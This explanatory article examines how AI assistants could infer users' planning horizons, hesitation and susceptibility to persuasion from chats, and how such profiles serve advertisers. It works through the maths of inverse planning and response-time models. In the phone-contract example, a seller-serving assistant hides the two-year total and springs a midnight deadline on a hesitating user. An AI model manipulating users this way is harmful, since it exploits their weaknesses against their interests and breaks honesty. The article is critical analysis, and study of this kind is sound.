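# How AI assistants infer the way users decide, and how such profiles are used to persuade

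## What is a decision pattern, and why would an AI assistant learn one?

A decision pattern is a regularity in how a person chooses. Some people compare every option before buying, while others take the first one that will do. Some think about what a purchase will cost over two years, others about what they have to pay today. Economists and psychologists have studied such regularities for decades, and advertisers have tried to profit from them for at least as long.

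Many decisions now happen in a new place, conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, an October 2026 announcement by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users and lists comparing options and making decisions among the things they do there. Such conversations give an assistant plenty of evidence about how its users decide. This does not mean that anyone turns the evidence into a profile, or that such a profile would work, but there are reasons to try, some in the user's interest and some in a seller's.

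### Who someone is, what they want, how they decide

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two phone contracts to take. One includes a new phone, costs nothing up front and runs for 24 months at €45 a month, for a total of €1,080. With the other, the user buys the same phone for €480 and pays €20 a month for service, for a total of €960 over the same two years.

During the chat, the user mentions being a student. This is knowledge of who the user is, as are age, occupation and personality. The user also wants a good camera and enough data to watch films on the train. These preferences and plans are knowledge of what the user wants. The conversation also gives clues to how the user decides. The user asks twice what is due today but never asks for the total. When the assistant mentions the 24-month term, the user doesn't reply for ten minutes, then comes back, reads that the €45 contract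 is the most popular one, and takes it.

Those last details bear on how the user decides. The questions about today's payment may point to a short planning horizon, the planning horizon being how far into the future a person takes consequences into account. They may also point to steep discounting, which means giving later rewards or costs much less weight than earlier ones. The ten-minute gap looks like hesitation, an observable delay or wavering before a choice. And if the remark about popularity tipped the balance, it tells the assistant something about the user's responsiveness, that is, how much a given kind of message changes what this particular person does or believes. (A set of such estimates, one for each influence strategy, makes up a persuasion profile.)

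None of these signs proves how a user decides. A student may take the more expensive contract because they don't have €480 in the bank, rather than because they are impatient. A user who doesn't reply for ten minutes may be on the phone.

Still, knowledge of how someone decides has a use that the rest lacks. A seller who knows that the student wants a good camera can choose what to offer. If the seller also knows that the student looks mainly at the first payment, the seller can tailor how the offer is presented, and could use the same trick next year to sell a laptop or a loan, provided the pattern is real and lasts that long.

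### What a conversation gives away

An online shop can record that a customer opened two offers, spent four minutes on the page and bought the first, but it has to guess why. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the user gives many of their reasons without being asked, such as a fear of being tied down, a friend who regretted a long contract or a plan to move abroad. The assistant can also ask for others. Each exchange is a little like an experiment on one person, because the assistant can try an argument and read the reply.

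*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024), by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, then at the University of Cambridge, gathers early research on this. They cite Staab and colleagues, who showed that language models can infer personal information from harmless-looking exchanges and can steer a conversation towards answers that reveal it. That research mostly concerns who someone is. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, using a writing assistant that suggested how to continue a text, is closer to decision patterns. The software treated a pause of 750 milliseconds as a request for help. It also measured how long people paused over each suggestion and how many they accepted.

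Jakesch and colleagues studied whether the assistant's opinions influenced the writers' own. Chaudhary and Penn argue that a system with the same measurements could keep refining its suggestions until the writer's opinions began to shift. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment involved no such refinement. An ordinary chat service may also have much coarser data. If it receives only finished messages, it can record the time between them but not what the user typed and deleted before sending.

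### One estimate, two uses

Suppose the assistant has correctly worked out that the student gives too much weight to the first payment. An assistant that serves the student can start its answer with the two-year totals, €1,080 and €960, while one that serves the phone company can open with "nothing to pay today" and leave the total for the small print. Both tell the truth, and both practise personalisation, which means changing a message or its timing based on information about the recipient. Both can also use the ten-minute silence, the first to ask what the worry is and the second to announce that the offer ends at midnight.

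The student may find it hard to tell which assistant they are using. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of AI shopping assistants, explains why advice and selling are hard to separate in chat. The model that answers a question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them. It adapts those descriptions during the conversation while building an impression of impartiality.

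Financial incentives can lead companies to build assistants that favour sellers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, points out that advertising gives an assistant's maker a reason to maximise the "conversion rate", the rate at which users click links or buy products. Companies that use a model for customer service have a similar reason to train it to sell and to keep customers from leaving. Subscriptions give the maker at least some reason to serve the user instead, since a user who pays for advice and finds it bad can cancel.

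### Nudges, persuasion and manipulation

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge in 2008 as a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. An assistant also nudges when it lists the cheaper phone contract first. It persuades when it tells the user something to change what they believe or do, for instance that the €45 contract costs €120 more in the end. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers dispute its exact definition, and some would count many nudges as manipulation.

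In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term hypernudge for a series of nudges that a system continually adjusts to one person's data, as if a cafeteria counter rearranged itself for each customer. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which forces the driver to do anything. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, when the driver ignores a turn, calculates another from the car's new position and live traffic data.

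According to Yeung, feedback in such a system runs in three directions. The system changes what a person sees in response to what that person does. Data flow back to whoever designed the choice, who can store them and use them for other purposes. Trends across all users also change what each of them sees. For the phone contract, this would mean that the assistant tries an argument about convenience when the one about popularity fails, the phone company records which argument worked, and the replies of thousands of other customers determine which argument the next student reads first.

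Yeung had search rankings and product recommendations in mind, years before ChatGPT. Her concept applies easily to assistants, because they can do everything a ranking does and can also rephrase, ask questions and reply. She supports her judgement that hypernudges are "extremely powerful" with argument and with the reach of the platforms, since a speed hump affects a car or two at a time while a change at Facebook affects millions of people at once. But reach does not show how much hypernudges influence any one person.

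### The "intention economy"

Chaudhary and Penn's "Beware the Intention Economy" (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 30 December 2024) makes the best-known argument that companies will build a business on this. It starts from the attention economy, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Social media companies attract attention and sell advertisers access to it. Chaudhary and Penn argue that in the intention economy, companies will trade in signals of what people are about to want and do.

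They illustrate the difference with a film ticket, in a passage the economist Timothy Taylor quotes on the blog Conversable Economist. Advertisers can already buy a person's present attention through the automated auctions that fill a web page with ads, or future attention by renting next month's billboard. With an LLM, they could also bid on what a person might do in the future. In the example, the assistant remembers that the user felt overworked and offers to book the film the two had discussed. It words the offer to suit the user's vocabulary, age, politics and taste for flattery, and a broker's auction has determined whose film it offers. Most of these traits describe who the user is, but a taste for flattery describes what the user responds to.

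In a University of Cambridge statement, the two researchers say companies are "already" developing tools to elicit, record, forecast and ultimately manipulate people's plans. The market itself is still a forecast. They predict that assistants will sell a user's intentions in real time, before the user has decided, possibly damaging elections, the press and fair competition. The paper calls the intention economy "more aspiration than reality" at the time of printing, and Penn adds that the developments need not be bad.

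Their evidence was what technology companies had published and what executives had said. OpenAI asked in 2023 for "data that expresses human intention". A product director at Shopify, which runs software for online shops, spoke that year about chatbots that work out "the user's intent", and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia talked about using LLMs to figure out intention and desire. Meta had released a dataset for understanding human intent in 2021. In 2024 Apple gave developers a framework, App Intents, with functions for predicting what a user might do next. These examples show keen interest in intent, but the word has a broad meaning. An assistant has to understand what a user means by "find me a cheap contract" before it can help at all, and a company collecting data for that purpose would talk in much the same way as one planning to sell what it learned.

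Chaudhary and Penn's most substantial example is Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances, at the level of human players. Playing well requires working out what the other players secretly intend. Cicero has a module that plans a strategy and a fairly small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, that writes messages to fit the plan. In their 2024 preprint, Chaudhary and Penn call this a proof of concept for steering people towards a purchase or a vote, and they note that Cicero's own developers warned that such an agent might learn to nudge its conversation partner. Cicero shows that a program can combine guesses about intentions with messages that serve a goal. But Diplomacy has a fixed board and a known set of moves, and its players expect one another to lie, so a student looking for a phone contract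 may be easier or harder to steer than a Diplomacy player.

The phrase "intention economy" once meant nearly the opposite. Doc Searls used it as the title of a 2012 book about markets in which customers announce what they want and sellers respond, so nobody needs to track the customers. In ProjectVRM's *The original and the eventual intention economy* (2026), Searls argues that AI agents could finally make this practical if people own and run their agents. In his view, today's assistants run inside the systems of companies whose interests may diverge from the user's.

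### Is it different from the attention economy?

Taylor is "only partially persuaded" that the intention economy is new, and recalls that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described in 1957 how business and politicians manipulate people's wants. Current advertising gives his doubt some support, since advertisers already infer from searches and browsing how likely a person is to buy and target their ads accordingly, as Rijo explains in *Explaining purchase intent* (2026). Chaudhary and Penn accept that part of what they describe sounds like better-targeted advertising, but argue that an LLM can act on a "higher order" of intention by influencing what people want to want, while an ordinary ad competes for a want they already have. Taylor grants that messages could become far more individual and could change with each reply. A year later, in *Economics of the attention economy* (2025),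 he described the intention economy as one that uses information "to influence what people intend".

Part of Chaudhary and Penn's forecast has since largely come true, as advertisers now bid through brokers on intent inferred from conversations. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence the answers and that advertisers do not see the conversations. By October, the ad system was interpreting a user's intent over several turns of a chat and running auctions on it, as Osmundson reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model reads the conversation and picks candidate ads, separately from the system that writes the replies. Advertisers also place bids through software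 from two outside brokers, Magnite and PubMatic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. But the intent they bid on is what the user wants, and search engines have long sold ads based on that.

A trade in decision patterns would go further, and it would need a longer record. One chat can reveal that a student wants a phone, but it takes several choices to show that the student regularly ignores later costs. It therefore matters how much chat history an ad system uses, and accounts differ. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, which covers the American test, lists chat history among the factors that shape the ads, unless the user switches personalisation off. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that the ads are based on the current conversation and not on past chats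 or memories. The two may describe different countries or settings.

The phone contract suggests a way to tell the two economies apart. Take two students who want the same phone, have the same budget and ask the same question. If advertisers pay the same to reach both students and both read the same pitch, Taylor's doubt stands. If advertisers pay more to reach one of them because a system has learned that this student gives in to deadlines, and a deadline then appears in the chat, they have bought a chance to exploit the way that student decides, which a search engine's keyword auction does not offer.

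## How can planning horizon and hesitation be inferred from what a person does?

To charge more to the student who gives in to deadlines, a system must first identify that student. It has to infer planning horizon and indecision from what a person chose, and perhaps how long they took, because it cannot observe either trait directly. Researchers call this inverse planning when the inference is from choices. The mathematics takes a few lines of probability theory, and one small example shows why it works and how it goes wrong.

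### From one choice to a planning horizon

Suppose a user is choosing between two 12-month broadband contracts. Contract A costs £10 a month for the first 3 months and £40 a month for the other 9. Contract B costs £25 a month throughout. Over the year, A costs £390 and B costs £300, but over the first 3 months A costs only £30, compared with £75 for B.

Inverse planning starts with a list of the kinds of person the user might be. Suppose there are only two. One looks 3 months ahead, so A seems £45 cheaper. The other looks 12 months ahead, so A seems £90 more expensive.

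Next comes a rule for how each kind of person chooses. It would be too strict to assume that everyone always takes the option that looks best to them, because people misread prices and click the wrong button. Most researchers use the softmax rule, which makes better-looking options more likely but never certain:

P(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / [the sum of e^(β × U(b)) over all options b]

Here U(a) is the value of option a to the person (for the contracts, minus the cost), and β is a weight that sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

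P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

Let β be 0.05 per pound. For the 3-month planner the difference is +45, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.25)), or 0.905. For the 12-month planner the difference is −90, and the probability is 0.011.

Bayes' rule then turns these numbers around. For each kind of person, it multiplies the probability of the observed choice by the probability of that kind before the choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If both kinds were equally likely at the start and the user picks A, the probability of the short horizon becomes

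(0.905 × 0.5) / (0.905 × 0.5 + 0.011 × 0.5) = 0.988

One click has moved the system from even odds to near certainty, which is somewhat suspicious. Part of the certainty comes from the assumed weight, β. If the user is choosing in a hurry and β is really 0.02, the short-horizon planner picks A with a probability of 0.711 and the long-horizon planner with a probability of 0.142, so the same click supports a short horizon with a probability of only 0.83.

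Hurry seems to have this effect. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people visual puzzles with eight possible answers and allowed them 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds for each. The fitted β rose steadily with the time allowed. With less time, people also relied more on the answers they had learned to expect, and a version of the rule that included this habit fitted their choices better than plain softmax. A far-sighted user who is rushing to catch a bus may therefore pick the contract with the familiar "£10 a month" banner, and a system that doesn't account for the rush will mistake the user for a short-sighted one.

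### Discounting

A horizon of exactly three months is a crude description, since it gives full weight to every pound up to a certain date and none to any pound after it. Economists more often let the weight fall gradually. Under exponential discounting, an amount x that arrives after a delay d is worth

x × γ^d

today, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra day or month takes off the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the amount is worth

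x / (1 + k × d)

so the weight drops fast at first and then levels off. A higher k means less patience.

The two formulas differ most clearly when people change their minds. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 now, so the person takes the $100. A month ahead, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait. But on day 30, the person takes the $100. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because an extra day's wait reduces the value by the same proportion whenever it comes.

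For the broadband contracts, A saves £15 in each of the first three months and costs an extra £15 in each of the next nine. If the first payment is due at once, an exponential discounter prefers A if each month of delay reduces a payment's value by more than about 18% (γ below about 0.82). A hyperbolic discounter prefers A if k is above about 0.51 a month. Choosing A is therefore consistent with a three-month horizon and with steep discounting of either kind. Other offers could distinguish these explanations. If A's price jumped to £400 in month 4, a strict three-month planner would still take it, but all except the steepest discounters would refuse. Experimenters who want to measure patience therefore ask dozens of questions with different amounts and delays.

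### What researchers have recovered from behaviour

Evans and colleagues built a program that infers a person's tastes, beliefs and discounting together from the route they take through a small simulated town. One character, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she discounts hyperbolically and does not foresee that she will. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. For each combination of tastes, beliefs, discount rate and β, the program calculates how likely the observed route is. It then applies Bayes' rule, as with the contracts but over a longer list of possibilities.

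In one test, a walker ended up at the doughnut chain on two trips out of three and at the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker liked the café better. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the trips to 50 people, 54% judged that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of 7 percentage points either way. Both results are close to an even split. The walker was invented, so there were no real tastes to check either result against.

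Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, estimated planning horizons from how people played a ten-round game. In each round, an investor decides how much money to hand to a trustee, the money is multiplied, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Playing well requires thinking about later rounds, because a trustee who is generous early may be luring the investor into a bigger loss. Hula and colleagues used exponential discounting and the softmax rule to calculate how players would act if they planned 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead. For each pair, they then looked for the planning horizons, levels of guilt about unequal shares and depths of reasoning about the partner that made the observed moves most likely.

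The method was first tested on simulated players whose planning horizons were known. It recovered guilt very reliably, but when the trustee was impulsive and planned only two rounds ahead, it often mistook an investor who planned seven rounds ahead for one who planned two. This happened because planning further ahead gains an investor nothing against a partner who grabs the money early, so far-sighted and near-sighted investors make the same moves.

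The model fitted the real data, from 195 pairs, better than chance but far from perfectly. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 0.31 for each move an investor actually made, compared with 0.20 for random guessing among the five possible moves. All the investors were healthy volunteers, but their estimated horizons were shorter when the trustee had borderline personality disorder or came from a group of lower socioeconomic status than when they played anonymous trustees from the main healthy group. Hula and colleagues point out that the shorter estimates may be accurate, because investors may really stop planning ahead when a partner is erratic. Either way, the estimate depends partly on the partner. A shop that changed its prices every day could make its customers look short-sighted for the same reason.

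Planning only a few rounds ahead could also leave a player open to exploitation. For almost all of a simulated game, a trustee who planned seven rounds ahead exploited an investor who planned only two ahead, even though the investor reasoned deeply enough about other people to recognize the trick.

A person may look only a little way ahead because looking further is hard work. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) try to measure that effort in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In their example, someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but heads for the blue one when the way to the orange star is hard to find. The orange star is no further away than before, so a softmax rule based on the value of each route cannot explain the switch. Their method assumes that the person searches a certain number of steps ahead and then acts on the best option found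 so far. It calculates the probability of each action for every possible search depth, then finds the mix of depths that best fits the person's recorded actions. This takes little computation, because a search that has reached step 20 has already passed through steps 1 to 19.

With simulated walkers whose search depths were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, the method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. In about 75,000 human chess moves, Jacob and colleagues found that the estimated amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. All three relationships make sense, which suggests that the estimates measure something real. But the method predicted only 44.2% of the moves, barely more than the 43.8% of the best rival model. The estimates also described groups of players, such as everyone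 within a range of ratings, rather than individuals. Two of the three influences, the opponent and the clock, are part of the situation, so if a user thinks one step ahead at midnight on a phone, a system's estimate of their planning reflects the hour and the device as well as the person.

### Short-sighted, short of money or about to cancel?

The broadband example included only two kinds of person, but real users vary more. A third kind, as likely as the others at the start, looks a whole year ahead but plans to cancel after month 3 because they are moving house. If both contracts allow this, the person compares £30 with £75 and picks A with a probability of 0.905, just as the short-sighted planner does. After one choice of A, the probabilities are 0.497 for the short-sighted planner, 0.497 for the one who plans to cancel and 0.006 for the one who looks 12 months ahead and stays. Even a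 hundred more choices of the same sort would not help the system tell the first two apart, because both would make each choice with the same probability.

A fourth kind of person understands the contracts perfectly but has only £15 a month to spare until a new job starts in month 4. This person can't afford B, so they pick A with probability 1. If all four kinds are equally likely at the outset, a user who picks A has a 0.355 probability of being short of cash, 0.321 of being short-sighted and 0.321 of planning to cancel. Adding explanations has lowered the probability of short-sightedness from 0.988 to 0.321, although the user did nothing different.

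| Kind of person | Chance of picking A | Two kinds | Three kinds | Four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 3 months ahead | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.497 | 0.321 |
| Looks 12 months ahead and stays | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Plans to cancel after month 3 | 0.905 | | 0.497 | 0.321 |
| Has only £15 a month for now | 1 | | | 0.355 |

How an assistant can help depends on which explanation is right. The short-sighted user will pay £90 more than necessary, so a helpful assistant would show them the yearly total. The user who plans to cancel is saving £45 and needs a reminder in month 3. Showing the yearly total to the user without cash would only annoy them.

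Offering contracts that cannot be cancelled can help a system tell some of these people apart. The person who is moving house then has to count all twelve months and picks A with a probability of 0.011. If the system considers three kinds of user, a second choice of A under those terms brings the probability of a short horizon back to 0.988. The user without cash would still pick A, so the system would have to learn about the new job in some other way, most easily by asking.

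No amount of data about a person's behaviour can reveal their goal and how they plan without some assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a short proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, which treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of planning. For any goal, however absurd, some way of planning would produce exactly the recorded behaviour, even if it is only one that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour regardless. By the same logic, even an infinite record could not distinguish a person who skilfully pursues a goal from one who pursues the opposite goal and gets every decision exactly wrong.

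Every estimate of a planning horizon depends on assumptions. Shah and colleagues examined some mild ones: that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and that either the person is reasonably good at getting what they want or the observer already knows the goal in some cases. In simulations, learning the planner from data sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that imitated the planner was imprecise, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. They concluded that, for now, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Knowing the goal helps a lot in everyday cases too. If a user has told the assistant "I want the cheapest deal over the year" and then picks A, the assistant has good reason to suspect a short horizon or a slip, because the stated goal rules out most other explanations.

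### Hesitation and the drift-diffusion model

The softmax rule doesn't model how long a choice takes. To learn anything from a pause, a system needs a model that does, and the most common one is the drift-diffusion model. It represents a decision as a marker that starts halfway between two posts, one for option A and one for option B. The marker drifts towards the option the person likes better, at a speed v that depends on how much better they like it, while random jolts push it back and forth. When it touches a post, the person chooses that option. The distance b from the start to either post represents caution, because a cautious person waits for more evidence before deciding.

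Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give the two formulas that matter here. If a positive v means a drift towards A, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. The formula for P(A) is the softmax rule for two options again, with 2bv in place of the weighted difference in value. The one for time adds something new. As v shrinks towards zero, the mean time rises to its maximum, b². People take longest over options they like about equally.

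That is also where a small push has the most effect. Suppose b is 2, time is measured in seconds, and a message such as "most popular" adds 0.25 to the drift towards A.

| Drift towards A (v) | Mean decision time | Chance of A | Chance of A after the push | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 4.0 s | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 pp |
| 0.5 | 3.0 s | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 pp |
| 1 | 1.9 s | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 pp |

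The same message raises the chance of choosing A by 23 percentage points for the undecided person, but by only about one point for the person who clearly favours A. It also has little effect on a convinced opponent with a drift of −1, whose chance of choosing A rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. A seller who could identify slow deciders would know whom to offer a discount.

Indifference is harder to spot than the table suggests, and a single pause is weak evidence of it, because response times vary widely. The indifferent person takes 4.0 seconds on average, but the standard deviation is 3.3 seconds, so many of their choices are quick. The person with a drift of 1 averages 1.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and is sometimes slow.

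Caution can also make a person slow to decide. If b rises from 2 to 3 and the drift stays at 1, the person takes 3.0 seconds on average, the same as the less cautious person with half the drift. But the cautious person already chooses A 99.8% of the time, so the message that made the other person 7 percentage points more likely to choose A adds only 0.2 points here. Inferring hesitation from a pause therefore requires knowing how long the person usually takes.

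### Preferences from response times

In the laboratory, where experimenters can collect hundreds of choices per person, response times carry information about preferences. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who can each have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both choose to wait, but Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. If everything else about them is equal, Anne is probably more patient, because the choice was easier for her.

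With a second question, an observer might not need to see the choices. Suppose Anne and Bob both took 5 seconds to answer the first question, and their choices are hidden. The experimenter then raises the delayed amount to $50, which makes the decision easier for a patient person and harder for an impatient one. If Bob now takes 4 seconds and Anne takes 6, Bob is on the patient side and Anne is on the impatient side.

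Konovalov and Krajbich studied response times in experiments about risk, patience and fairness. In the patience experiment, 41 people repeatedly chose between $25 at once and up to $54 after a delay of 7 to 200 days. In all the experiments, people were slowest when the two options were about equally attractive to them. Rankings of people based on response times alone agreed significantly with rankings based on their choices. When the experimenters repeated a question, people were more likely to reverse answers they had given slowly. This is the study's best evidence that slow choices are easier to change, although the experimenters did not try to sway anyone.

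*Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* found a similar result. It estimated discount rates from people's choices between money now and more money later, and separately from only the time they took to choose. The two sets of estimates were nearly identical.

Response times add less when choices are also available. Echenique and colleagues took existing data on 100 people who had chosen between a smaller sum at once and $10 later. For each person, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to 100 choices and predicted about 40 others. The model got 6.3% of the predictions wrong with response times and 7.5% without them, a difference of about half a choice per person. Response times changed the estimates of patience more noticeably, with nearly nine in ten people coming out as more patient than their choices alone suggested. If purchases resemble these choices, a company with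 a long record of someone's purchases would predict them only a little more accurately by also timing them.

Others have extended the method. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, combined response times with the drift-diffusion model and, as Konovalov and Krajbich report, predicted people's food choices better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer proved in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that when choices are noisy, the pattern of response times can reveal which option a person really prefers. Under further assumptions about the noise, it also reveals preferences between options the person has never compared. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies response times to bandit problems, in which a program must decide what to try next while still learning. An assistant that chooses its next question based on the user's last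 answer faces such a problem.

### Pauses in a chat

Konovalov and Krajbich imagine an online seller who notices which products a customer lingers over before rejecting them all, and then advertises similar ones. This is plausible, but the experiments were much more controlled than a shop or a chat. In the study of patience, people lay in a brain scanner, saw one offer at a time and had three seconds to press one of two buttons.

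In a chat, users spend most of the time between messages reading and typing rather than deciding. A user who reads 240 words a minute and types 40 needs 50 seconds to read a 200-word answer and 30 seconds to type a 20-word reply. In the table above, the undecided person and the one with a clear favourite differed by only about two seconds. If the user reads 10% more slowly than the system's estimate, because they are tired or the answer is in their second language, the error is about five seconds, more than twice that difference. An interruption, such as answering the door, can add ten minutes.

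Even without an interruption, a slow answer has several possible causes. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* lists four that researchers use response-time models to separate: how easy the decision is, how cautious the person is, whether they leaned towards one answer from the start, and how long they spent on things other than deciding, such as seeing the question and moving a finger. White and Kitchen (2022) call inferring a mental cause from performance on such a task the reverse-inference problem. Developers who train language models on human judgements face the same problem. They would like to use the time a person takes to compare two answers as a sign of how strongly the person prefers one, but Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, warn that such signals are often noisy and confounded.

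Some designs make pauses easier to interpret. If an assistant ends its answer with two buttons, the user's response time no longer includes typing. Comparing each pause with the same user's earlier pauses over messages of similar length removes some of the differences in reading speed and caution. Timing people over short suggestions, as Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant did, also reduces these differences. Mouse tracking, or sensors for heart rate or pupil size, could provide more clues.

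### Can a language model estimate these traits from what people write?

A user who writes "I'll worry about the price when I have a job" reveals more than any pause could. A language model could probably use such a remark to guess how patient or cautious the writer is. There is little direct evidence for this, and much of the recent research that sounds relevant addresses other questions.

Many studies measure the patience of the models themselves. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time (2026)* cites five papers that ask language models now-or-later questions, as economists do with people. *EconEvals (2025)* is a little more relevant because it has a model choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, then calculates the interest rate its choices imply. In another version, the prompt states the interest rate the user wants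 applied, and the test measures whether the model's choices match it. An assistant would need this skill to act on a user's discount rate, but the test doesn't show whether it could infer that rate, because the prompt supplies it.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs (2025)* tests how two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, judge invented people's willingness to take risks. Another language model wrote the 400 descriptions of these people. A model can do well on this test by knowing common stereotypes, such as that young men gamble and retired people buy bonds. The same guess may be wrong for a particular retired person, and a profile is most useful for people who don't fit the stereotype.

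Two projects use real people. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations (2026)* collects the rules of thumb and strategies people use when they discuss decisions with one another, and uses a language model to label them in many conversations. It describes what happens in a conversation but not how an individual speaker tends to decide. *Reflecti-Mate (2026)* is an assistant for major life decisions that adapts its questions to whether the user reasons mainly through facts or through feelings. Its evaluation covered the users' language and how helpful they found the assistant.

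A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could have a few hundred people answer now-or-later questions, estimate k for each person, then give a language model their ordinary chats and compare its guesses with the measured values. They would also have to check that the model does better than a guess from age and income alone. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for patience or risk, so it is unclear how well current models would do. A company with millions of chats and purchase records could run the comparison without publishing it.

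There is better evidence on how easily an assistant can misread a pattern in a conversation. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) studied 62 people facing a big life decision. Its assistant, a modified Reflecti-Mate, sorted everything a user said into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. When one of these dominated, the original Reflecti-Mate would have treated this as a sign that the user was neglecting the others and steered the conversation to the least covered one. The modified version instead paused, pointed out the pattern, and asked the user why it might have arisen and what to talk about next.

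It did this 232 times, and the answers fell into nine groups. In 28% of cases, users said they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most. In 14% they named an emotion, such as guilt, and in 7% they had no idea. Nineteen moments looked practically the same to the assistant, with feelings ahead by a similar margin, but users gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation for them. The original assistant would have treated all 19 alike. Across the whole study, users wanted to go where the original assistant would have steered them only 45% of the time.

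If a system silently labels a user "avoids the facts", the user has no chance to object. Asking users to explain their choices is not fully reliable either. Tarvirdians and colleagues caution that people may make up a plausible reason afterward, so users may be inferring their reasons from their own actions, as inverse planning does.

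## How does a system learn which messages a person responds to?

A system can learn which messages a person responds to by trying different ones and counting the results, even though people cannot always explain their own choices. The student in the phone example took the €45 contract after reading that it was the most popular one, which may have been a coincidence. But if the student also chooses the most popular laptop and gym, a seller has good reason to mention popularity next time.

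Around 2010, Maurits Kaptein of Eindhoven University of Technology and Dean Eckles of Stanford University began to write about persuasion profiles. Kaptein later tested them with emails, text messages and online shops. The profiles use a simple algorithm, but the results are mixed.

### Influence strategies

An influence strategy makes people more likely to comply with a request without changing the request itself. Kaptein used six strategies described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, all of which could be used to sell a phone contract.

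| Strategy | Why it can work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People trust experts | "Consumer experts recommend this plan" |
| Social proof | People do what others do | "Most students choose this plan" |
| Scarcity | People value what is running out | "This offer ends at midnight" |
| Commitment | People try to act consistently | "You said you wanted to settle this today" |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | "Your first month was a gift from us" |
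| Liking | People say yes to those they like | A recommendation from a friend |

A strategy that works on average can fail badly with a particular person. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) cites a finding by Kaptein and Eckles that appeals to authority raise compliance overall but may backfire with up to 35% of people. Each person's responses also seem to be consistent. *Persuasion Profiling* (2012), an account of this research for web designers, reports that someone who ignores an authority today will probably ignore one tomorrow. It adds that a well-chosen strategy works better than all of them at once, so a system has to choose which one to use.

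*Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes explicit profiles, which come from a questionnaire about what usually sways the person, from implicit profiles, which come from the person's behaviour. To build an implicit profile, a system must recognise the same person each time, make one request in several ways and observe whether each version worked. Kaptein and others did this with a screen in an office hallway that encouraged people to take the stairs. The system recognised passers-by from their phones' Bluetooth signals, showed each of them a message and recorded whether they took the stairs. More people did so when the system chose the message based on their profile than when it picked one at random.

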